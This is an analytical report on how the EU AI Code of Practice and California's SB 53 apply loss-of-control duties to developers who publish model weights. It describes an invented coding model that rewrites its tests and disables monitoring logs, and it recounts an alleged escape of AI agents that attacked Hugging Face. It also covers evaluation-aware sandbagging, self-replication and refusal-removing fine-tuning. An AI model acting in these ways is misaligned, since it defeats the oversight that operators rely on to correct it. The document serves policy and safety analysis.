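# Loss-of-control duties for open-weight AI models under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

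## Open weights, misalignment and the two legal texts

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Two legal texts from 2025 cover the most capable AI models, whether their weights are open or kept on company servers. They are the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Both list loss of control among the dangers that developers have to address. Loss of control means roughly that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

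A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up much of its control over the model on release. This section examines what duties the two texts place on such a developer, and whether developers who publish weights have responded to those duties in a way that could have changed what they released.

### What publishing the weights means

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large model has billions of weights. Anyone who has the file containing them and a fairly short program to run it has a working copy of the model.

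A company that keeps a model's weights private sells access to the model, which runs on the company's servers. The company can filter what users send and what the model returns, keep logs, close accounts or quickly replace the model. Once it publishes the weights, other people can also run the model on their own machines, where the company can do none of this.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take back the copies. The developer can delete its download page and write a stricter licence for the next version, but people who already have the file can keep it and pass it on. Measure 4.2 of the Code applies when a model's risks are unacceptable or soon will be. It requires the developer to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text that the non-profit Future of Life Institute maintains.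 Each of these steps has an effect on a hosted model, but for published weights, withdrawal only stops new downloads from one page, and a recall is only a request that people delete their copies.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped a research environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said it restricted access to the research model involved, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. That may not have been enough, but OpenAI could do it only because, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, it still controlled the weights.

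The developer of an open-weight model also has no logs of how people use it on their own machines, so it learns about problems from users who write in, from researchers or from the news. Some of the monitoring methods that the Code gives as examples still work, such as bug bounties and watching public forums, but the developer can log the model's inputs and outputs only on services it runs itself.

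Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it. Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples, costs a tiny fraction of the original run. People do it for good reasons, such as improving a model's grasp of medical vocabulary, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Filters that sit outside the model are even easier to remove, because whoever runs the copy can leave them out. The Code lists release and distribution strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it names fine-tuning attacks among the pressures that safeguards should withstand.

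Open release may well also make it more likely that somebody finds a hidden fault, because outside researchers can examine the internals of a published model, retrain it and run tests that its developer never thought of, all without asking permission. The Code counts a public download as one way to give independent evaluators the access they need. But these researchers find the fault only after the developer has lost the means to correct it in every copy.

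Under both texts, publishing a model's weights changes the developer's duties. The Code's duty to protect weights against theft ends when the developer makes them available for public download. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they secure *unreleased* weights. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment and brings the duties that apply to it.

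### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

People often confuse misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Misuse is something a person does, such as getting a model's help with a cyberattack. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is an outcome that either misuse or misalignment can lead to.

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes and maintains working software, and trains it by rewarding it whenever its code passes automated checks. The training instead produces a model that gets the checks to pass by any available means, including rewriting them and switching off the logs that would record the change. The model passes the developer's pre-release tests because the test tasks are short and look unlike real work, and it behaves well in such settings. The developer publishes the weights. Two months later, a company running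 the model on its own servers discovers that it has been disabling monitoring on long jobs.

The company had asked for routine maintenance, so this was not a case of misuse. A test of the model's capabilities would not have revealed the problem either, because any good coding model can edit files and turn off logs. The fault lies in the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, and a developer has to test for those separately.

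It is less clear whether the company has lost control, since it can still switch off its own copy. Other operators have already partly lost the ability to direct the model, and they may never notice because it disables the logs they would use to detect the problem. The developer can train and announce a corrected version, but it does not know who runs the old one, and some users may prefer the old one because it scores better on their checks.

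The example is invented, but the Code's drafters anticipated its central feature. Their definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and then under-performs or otherwise undermines oversight.

The terms should be kept separate because a safeguard against misuse may do very little about misalignment. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents addresses misuse but does not show how the model behaves on a long unsupervised job. A developer can therefore publish extensive, careful test results on weapons and hacking while barely addressing misalignment. The categories do sometimes overlap. Someone could cause loss of control through misuse by retraining an open model to resist shutdown and then running it. Careless fine-tuning could also make a well-behaved model misaligned.

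The Code draws these distinctions more carefully than SB 53 does. It lists misalignment with human intent among the model propensities that can give rise to risk, and separately lists loss of control as one of four risks that every developer relying on the chapter must assess. (The other three are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.) In SB 53 the distinction appears in a legislative finding, a statement of the reasons for the law, which refers to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The statute's definitions include no term for misalignment, so a developer has to address it through the outcomes that the law does define.

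### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is based on the EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law. Article 55 of the Act sets extra duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its class for the most capable general-purpose models. Models usually enter this class by reaching a threshold of training compute. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. CSET also calls the Act relatively vague on how to fulfil these duties, and the Code exists to supply the missing detail.

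Thirteen independent experts developed the Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders including model providers, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the experts chaired or vice-chaired the work on the safety chapter. The three chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement published with the text, the nine acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but judged the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

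The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies to the small number of providers covered by Article 55, and only this chapter deals with loss of control. Its central rule is that a developer goes ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

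Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories gain less administrative burden and "more legal certainty and trust". The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

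CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators will assume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the Act. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code's own wording is the safer guide. A signatory who carries out every measure has a strong argument that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can still reject it.

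One of the Code's recitals (the introductory clauses that guide interpretation) states that signatories should read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and that this is particularly important given the pace of AI development. This matters for open weights because several measures fit a hosted model much better than a published one. A developer of open weights arguably cannot treat the poor fit as an exemption, and has to work out what would serve each measure's purpose in its own case.

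The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce those duties by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls started a year later, on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance.

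### California's SB 53

SB 53 is a statute, so any developer that meets its definitions must comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, the most advanced current models.

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 would have made the largest developers submit to outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" and face clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). Loss of control was already part of the case for that bill; a California State Assembly committee analysis refers to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed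 it in September 2024.

Accounts of his reasons for the veto differ, though they could both be true. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, writes that he objected to the bill because it targeted all large models regardless of their risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to opposition from the technology industry.

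When Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill, he also set up a group of experts, whose advice emphasised transparency and risk reduction more than penalties, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Wiener's second bill followed that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

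The legislature found that major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so SB 53 makes the reporting mandatory. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about either the risk or its own compliance. Nothing in the law forbids releasing a model because it is dangerous, but if a developer's framework promises to hold a model back under certain conditions, the developer must keep that promise. A vague framework leaves much less to enforce. The legislature seems to have recognized this limit, since it acknowledged in one finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

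The Code and SB 53 also differ in who can read what developers report. Under the Code, signatories send the full account of a model's risks to the AI Office, and CSET criticises how little of it they have to publish. Under SB 53, developers must publish the main required documents on their websites. SB 53 may therefore be more useful to people outside government who want to know how an open-weight developer has dealt with misalignment, even though it demands less of developers.

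California may change its law. In November the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026); the company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. In the same week Newsom released a new expert panel's recommendations, described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel recommends that independent auditors test models, that developers prove they can shut their models down in an emergency, and that state officials have the power to order a shutdown when a company refuses to act. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. If they adopt the shutdown proposals, they will have to decide what to require of a developer whose model already runs on thousands of other people's machines.

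## Deciding whether an open-weight model is covered

Whether a developer has duties under either text depends mostly on how much computation it used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations such as multiplications. The EU's threshold for its most capable class of models is 10^25 operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model from either law.

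### The EU tests

The AI Act's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the relevant definitions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a rough test, the Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however much compute its training used.

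A general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. The notification may therefore be due months before there are any weights to publish.

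A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will look at benchmark results and how far the model exceeds the threshold. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models at the time, a model slightly above the 10^25 threshold should have a better case as newer models advance. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class, since it treats them as part of managing the risk. An open-weight developer therefore can't avoid classification by citing its refusal training, which users could remove anyway.

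The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the weights are already public when its duties begin, the provider can still assess the risk, but it can no longer do so before release.

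The duties also depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. One of the Commission's examples is uploading a model to a public repository for direct download. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. The developer's location doesn't matter, though a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

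A developer can exclude the EU market if it does so "in a clear and unequivocal way". A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. That company may struggle to assess loss of control in a model it did not train. The Commission gives no example of an adequate exclusion, so it is unclear whether excluding the EU in the licence is enough if people there can still download the model.

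### The open-source exemptions

Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act, providers of some open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

An open-weight model counts as open-source under the EU AI Act only if the provider publishes information about the model's architecture and use along with the weights. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for any of this. A licence that permits only research use does not qualify, nor does one that requires separate permission above a certain number of users.

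The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. A recital to the Act treats published weights and accompanying information as a form of transparency, so it is reasonable to exempt open models from some paperwork. But published weights do not show that anyone tested the model for dangerous behaviour or decided that the risk was acceptable. The exemptions never covered the Article 55 duties to do those things, so the developer of an open model with systemic risk must do the same safety work as the developer of a closed one.

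The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mostly concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category, and none alters the 10^25 threshold or the open-source exemptions. Mondaq dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document. This is probably a mistake, but a developer should check for a newer version. The Commission can also adjust the threshold without a new law from Parliament.

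### When someone else modifies the model

Anyone can retrain a published model, but under the Commission's guidelines they take on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier who exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

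Few people who modify a model will reach the compute threshold for becoming a provider. For example, fine-tuning a model with 49 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to remove its refusals takes about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/100,000 of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

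The compute figure leaves some room for argument because it is only indicative, and a modification that uses little compute could greatly change a model's systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment. The FAQ, however, presents the one-third figure as decisive.

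In practice, the original developer keeps most of the responsibility for modifications that take little compute. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the Code lists the removal of guardrails as a source of risk. An open-weight developer should therefore assess both the model it publishes and the versions other people could make from it with little compute.

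### California's tests

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the definition includes compute that the developer intends to use, so coverage can begin before the model is finished. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer, so a developer that keeps improving an older model should keep a running total.

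SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude someone who only fine-tunes another company's model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 10^26 operations to train and uses another 4 × 10^25 to retrain it. The retraining exceeds the EU's threshold of one-third of the original compute, so the company would normally become a provider under EU rules, but it is probably not a frontier developer in California.

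SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Most of its duties that matter for a release begin when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Releasing the weights fits that definition. The law makes an exception for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can first send the weights to an outside tester without triggering those duties. A developer that described a public release as a research preview would have to show that development or evaluation was the primary purpose.

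Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. In the transparency report for each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

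A frontier developer below the revenue line owes much less. Its transparency report has to contain:

- its website address and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

None of these items concerns loss of control. The smaller developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

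Under SB 53, a developer with less than $500 million in sales could publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without publishing any assessment of whether people might lose control of it. The law does not seem to require the developer to carry out such an assessment. The duty to be truthful applies only to what the company chooses to say, which may give a cautious company a reason to say little. Training at this scale is expensive, but a start-up can pay for it with investors' money long before its sales reach $500 million. A laboratory that belongs to a large corporation can't use this gap, because its parent's revenue counts toward the threshold.

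The legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, taking into account input from the open-source community, among others.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good first estimate:

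compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so the number of parameters active for each token is much lower than the total.

The Commission's guidelines give this formula only for dense models, using total parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, using active parameters follows the guidelines' more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. Using total parameters could overstate the compute many times over.

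At 6 operations per active parameter per token, a model with 49 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 operations after training on about 34 trillion tokens, and 10^26 after about 340 trillion. A dense model with 30 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after about 56 trillion.

The highest token count in the Commission's worked examples is 36 trillion, for two small, unnamed language models. The table uses that count for the two larger examples as well. It also includes Mistral Large 2, an older open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists this model among those above 10^25 but shows no calculation. When Mistral AI released the model in July 2024, it gave the size as 123 billion parameters in a dense design.

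| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from the Commission's examples | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Hypothetical dense model | 30 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Hypothetical mixture-of-experts model | 49 billion | 36 trillion | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes, narrowly | No |
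| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | Not stated | More than 10^25 | Yes | Unknown |

A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach California's threshold. An open-weight model can therefore easily fall under the EU's safety duties without being covered by SB 53.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent, which matters for models close to the threshold. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.17 × 10^25. It should record its method and assumptions, as the Commission expects, and update the figure as it trains the model further.

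A developer can also count training operations from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This may be easier when training involves a lot of reinforcement learning, because tokens are then harder to count. One of the Commission's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. On that assumption, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours and 10^26 take about 56 million.

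Outsiders who know only the active parameters and the tokens in the main training run can use the formula to calculate only a minimum for training compute, because later training and privately generated data can add to the total. If the developer publishes neither figure, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model exceeds the threshold.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. They also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generated. Both methods can produce a capable model whose own training run was fairly small.

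Under the EU guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including any data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. For publicly accessible synthetic data, it counts only the compute used to train on that data. It does not count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model.

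Suppose a company distils a private model with 500 billion active parameters into the 30-billion-parameter model in the table, and the private model generates 5 trillion of the 36 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating the synthetic data takes about 5 × 10^24 operations. Adding the training run brings the total to 1.15 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. On a literal reading, the company could reduce the count to 6.5 × 10^24 by publishing the synthetic data, even though the model would be the same.

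The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does with a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. The Commission acknowledges that distillation makes it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins, and the guidelines leave that question open. A developer that distils its own systemic-risk model may therefore be wrong to assume that the smaller version is not a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate the smaller model as one if its capabilities warrant it, regardless of its training compute.

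SB 53 mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. It defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a narrow reading would leave out the compute used to produce the training data. A broader reading is possible because the law lists what the count "shall include" without stating that the list is complete. Treating distillation as a "material modification" of the parent model seems strained when the smaller model has its own separate weights. A developer can calculate the total with and without the compute used to produce the training data, and the choice of reading matters only if the two results fall on different sides of 10^26.

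On the narrow reading, a company could train a private model with more than 10^26 operations, distil it into a smaller model and publish only the smaller model's weights. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the private model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one.

### Who has signed the Code

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's list names 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier copy has 28 names. Many of the signatories are small, and the safety chapter matters only to those with a model in the systemic-risk class.

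xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety* adds that xAI considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions too broad. These objections don't concern the loss-of-control duties, which xAI accepted.

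Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It announced this on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, according to *AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats. TechInformed reports that Meta called the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". In July 2026 Meta joined a different EU code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*.

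NVIDIA and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi are also missing from the European Commission's list of signatories. Their absence does not mean they refused, and they may still sign, since there is no deadline.

A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice must still meet all the obligations in Article 55, from evaluation to cybersecurity, if its model is in the systemic-risk class. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission counts loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and does not limit this requirement to signatories.

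Signing the Code changes how a provider proves that it complies. Under the guidelines, a non-signatory has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them one by one with the Code's measures. The explanation can include the provider's own safety framework, such as Meta's, or safety documents like those some Chinese developers publish, but these have no special legal standing. The AI Office may also ask non-signatories for information and model access more often than it asks signatories. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission may reduce a signatory's fine in view of what it did under the Code.

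The AI Office began using its powers within weeks of receiving them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

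Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named any of them, so the public doesn't know whether it has asked a Chinese open-weight developer about safety or only about training data.

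## Identifying loss of control when the developer no longer holds the model

If the rules cover a developer's model, the developer must identify how the model could cause severe harm. The Code of Practice and SB 53 both describe loss of control in terms of the people who are supposed to control the model. After a developer publishes the weights, it doesn't know most of those people, and neither description mentions that situation.

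### How the two definitions differ

Appendix 1.4 of the Code covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". SB 53 does not define loss of control, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a near equivalent, a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

| Element | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose control | "Humans", with no definition | The frontier developer or the user, with no definition of "user" |
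| What happens | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades control |
| Possible origins | Eight, including misalignment and deception | None named |
| Harm | No numerical minimum; the developer estimates probability and severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Developer's part in the harm | The risk stems from the model | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model materially contributes |

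People can lose the ability to shut down a model without the model doing anything unusual. For example, a company might install it on so many servers that nobody knows where all the copies are. This fits the Code's wording but probably not SB 53's, because "evading" suggests that the model does something to escape control.

The Code lists eight origins of loss of control, including misalignment with human intent or values, power-seeking, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A developer that shows its model can't copy itself has therefore addressed only one of them. SB 53 lists no origins, but a developer would struggle to explain why a model would evade control without considering how the model tends to behave.

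Loss of control is one of the Code's "specified" systemic risks. Measure 2.1 requires the developer to list other possible risks, study them and decide which are systemic, but the developer must treat the specified risks as systemic from the start. It may conclude after analysis that its model poses little risk of loss of control, but it must do the analysis even if it considers the risk far-fetched. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. A large developer's framework must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but no clause requires a threshold for each category. A framework without a threshold for models evading control would still look incomplete.

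The Code's definition of loss of control is easy to adopt, but applying it to a particular model and kind of release takes work. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document from a non-profit that tests AI models, repeats the definition almost word for word.

### Where the risk comes from

Appendix 1.3 of the Code sorts sources of risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group covering the model's affordances (what its setup allows it to do, such as using tools) and surroundings. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as broader than companies' existing practice.

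A developer needs findings on both the model's capabilities and its propensities. The capabilities include operating autonomously, evading human oversight and recognising evaluations. The propensities include misalignment with human intent or values, power-seeking, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems.

When a model's weights are open, finding that it lacks a dangerous propensity is less reassuring than finding that it lacks a dangerous capability. Operators can change a model's propensities with a little retraining, whereas adding a major new capability usually takes much more. If the developer finds no inclination to resist shutdown, that finding applies only to the version it tested, though it still matters because many people will run that version unchanged. If the model is capable of evading oversight, the developer should also consider what happens when someone's retraining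 makes it inclined to do so, whether deliberately or by accident.

The Code's glossary supports this approach. It defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory or other actors. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

An open-weight developer doesn't control several sources in the third group, such as the tools an operator connects and how closely anyone supervises the model, so it has to make assumptions about them. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others will build around the model and the computing power they will use. A developer would find it hard to defend the assumption that every operator will supervise the model closely.

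Self-replication becomes easier once a model's weights are public. The model can download them instead of breaking into secure storage, but it still needs a computer powerful enough to run a copy of itself.

### SB 53's conditions and exclusions

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's own activity must contribute materially to the harm. Publishing the weights is deployment, and nobody could run a downloaded copy if the developer hadn't published them. A developer could still argue that a stranger's retraining contributed far more to the harm than the original model did. The Future of Privacy Forum compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as it stood in 2025, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". The developer's argument is weaker in California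 because SB 53 lacks those qualifiers.

Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says that an employee reporting a danger would have to show that it is "foreseeable" and "material". That may overstate the burden, because the law protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. Even so, an employee who fears what unknown operators will do with a model has less evidence than one who saw it misbehave in the company's own tests.

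The "single incident" requirement could matter more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, shows that the bill then covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law lowers the threshold from more than 100 deaths or injuries to more than 50 but keeps only "single incident". If thousands of copies of a published model shared a fault and each caused a modest loss, the total could pass $1 billion, yet the developer could argue that these were thousands of separate incidents.

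SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from the definition:

- **Information that is publicly accessible elsewhere.** The exclusion covers what a model outputs if a source other than a foundation model offers it in substantially similar form. It does little for loss of control, where the harm comes from what the model does. A developer also can't rely on another company's open model as the alternative source, because that is a foundation model too.
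- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** An agency can download an open-weight model without telling the developer. Running the model would presumably be lawful activity, but it is unclear whether the exclusion would still apply if the model escaped the agency's control.
- **Harm in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.** Operators always combine a downloaded model with software of their own. If a faulty script deletes a database after the model has given a harmless answer, the exclusion should apply. If the model itself decides to delete the database, it probably doesn't.

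Under a separate section, a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a fall in share prices after an incident doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

### Whose control counts in California

SB 53's phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer" has a clear meaning while the developer holds the only copies. After publication, the developer has no control over other people's copies, so they can't evade its control. This part of the definition still covers those copies only because it adds "or user". In ordinary English, a company that runs a downloaded model is its user, but it is unclear from the law whether the word also includes that company's customers.

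Published summaries treat these two words differently. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) keeps them. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, shortens the phrase to "evading developer control". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, simply calls the category loss of control. Goodwin was probably just condensing the text, but an open-weight developer that relied on its version could wrongly conclude that the category no longer applies after release.

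A user who doesn't want control over a model could retrain a copy to act independently and set it running. The copy would not evade anyone's control unless that user later tried to stop it. Another category in SB 53 could still apply, because it covers cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", whether or not the model evades anyone's control.

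Two other provisions fit published models poorly. One covers critical safety incidents in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but not those in which a copy deceives another company running it. The other requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight, but only when the risk comes from their own internal use.

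The law's list of incidents also includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but doesn't specify whose control. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post from before the bill passed, calls the term vague. That vagueness may widen the law's reach for open-weight models, because nothing limits the phrase to the developer's control. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), supports a broad reading. It describes loss of control as models operating in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer", and that overseer could work for any company that runs a copy.

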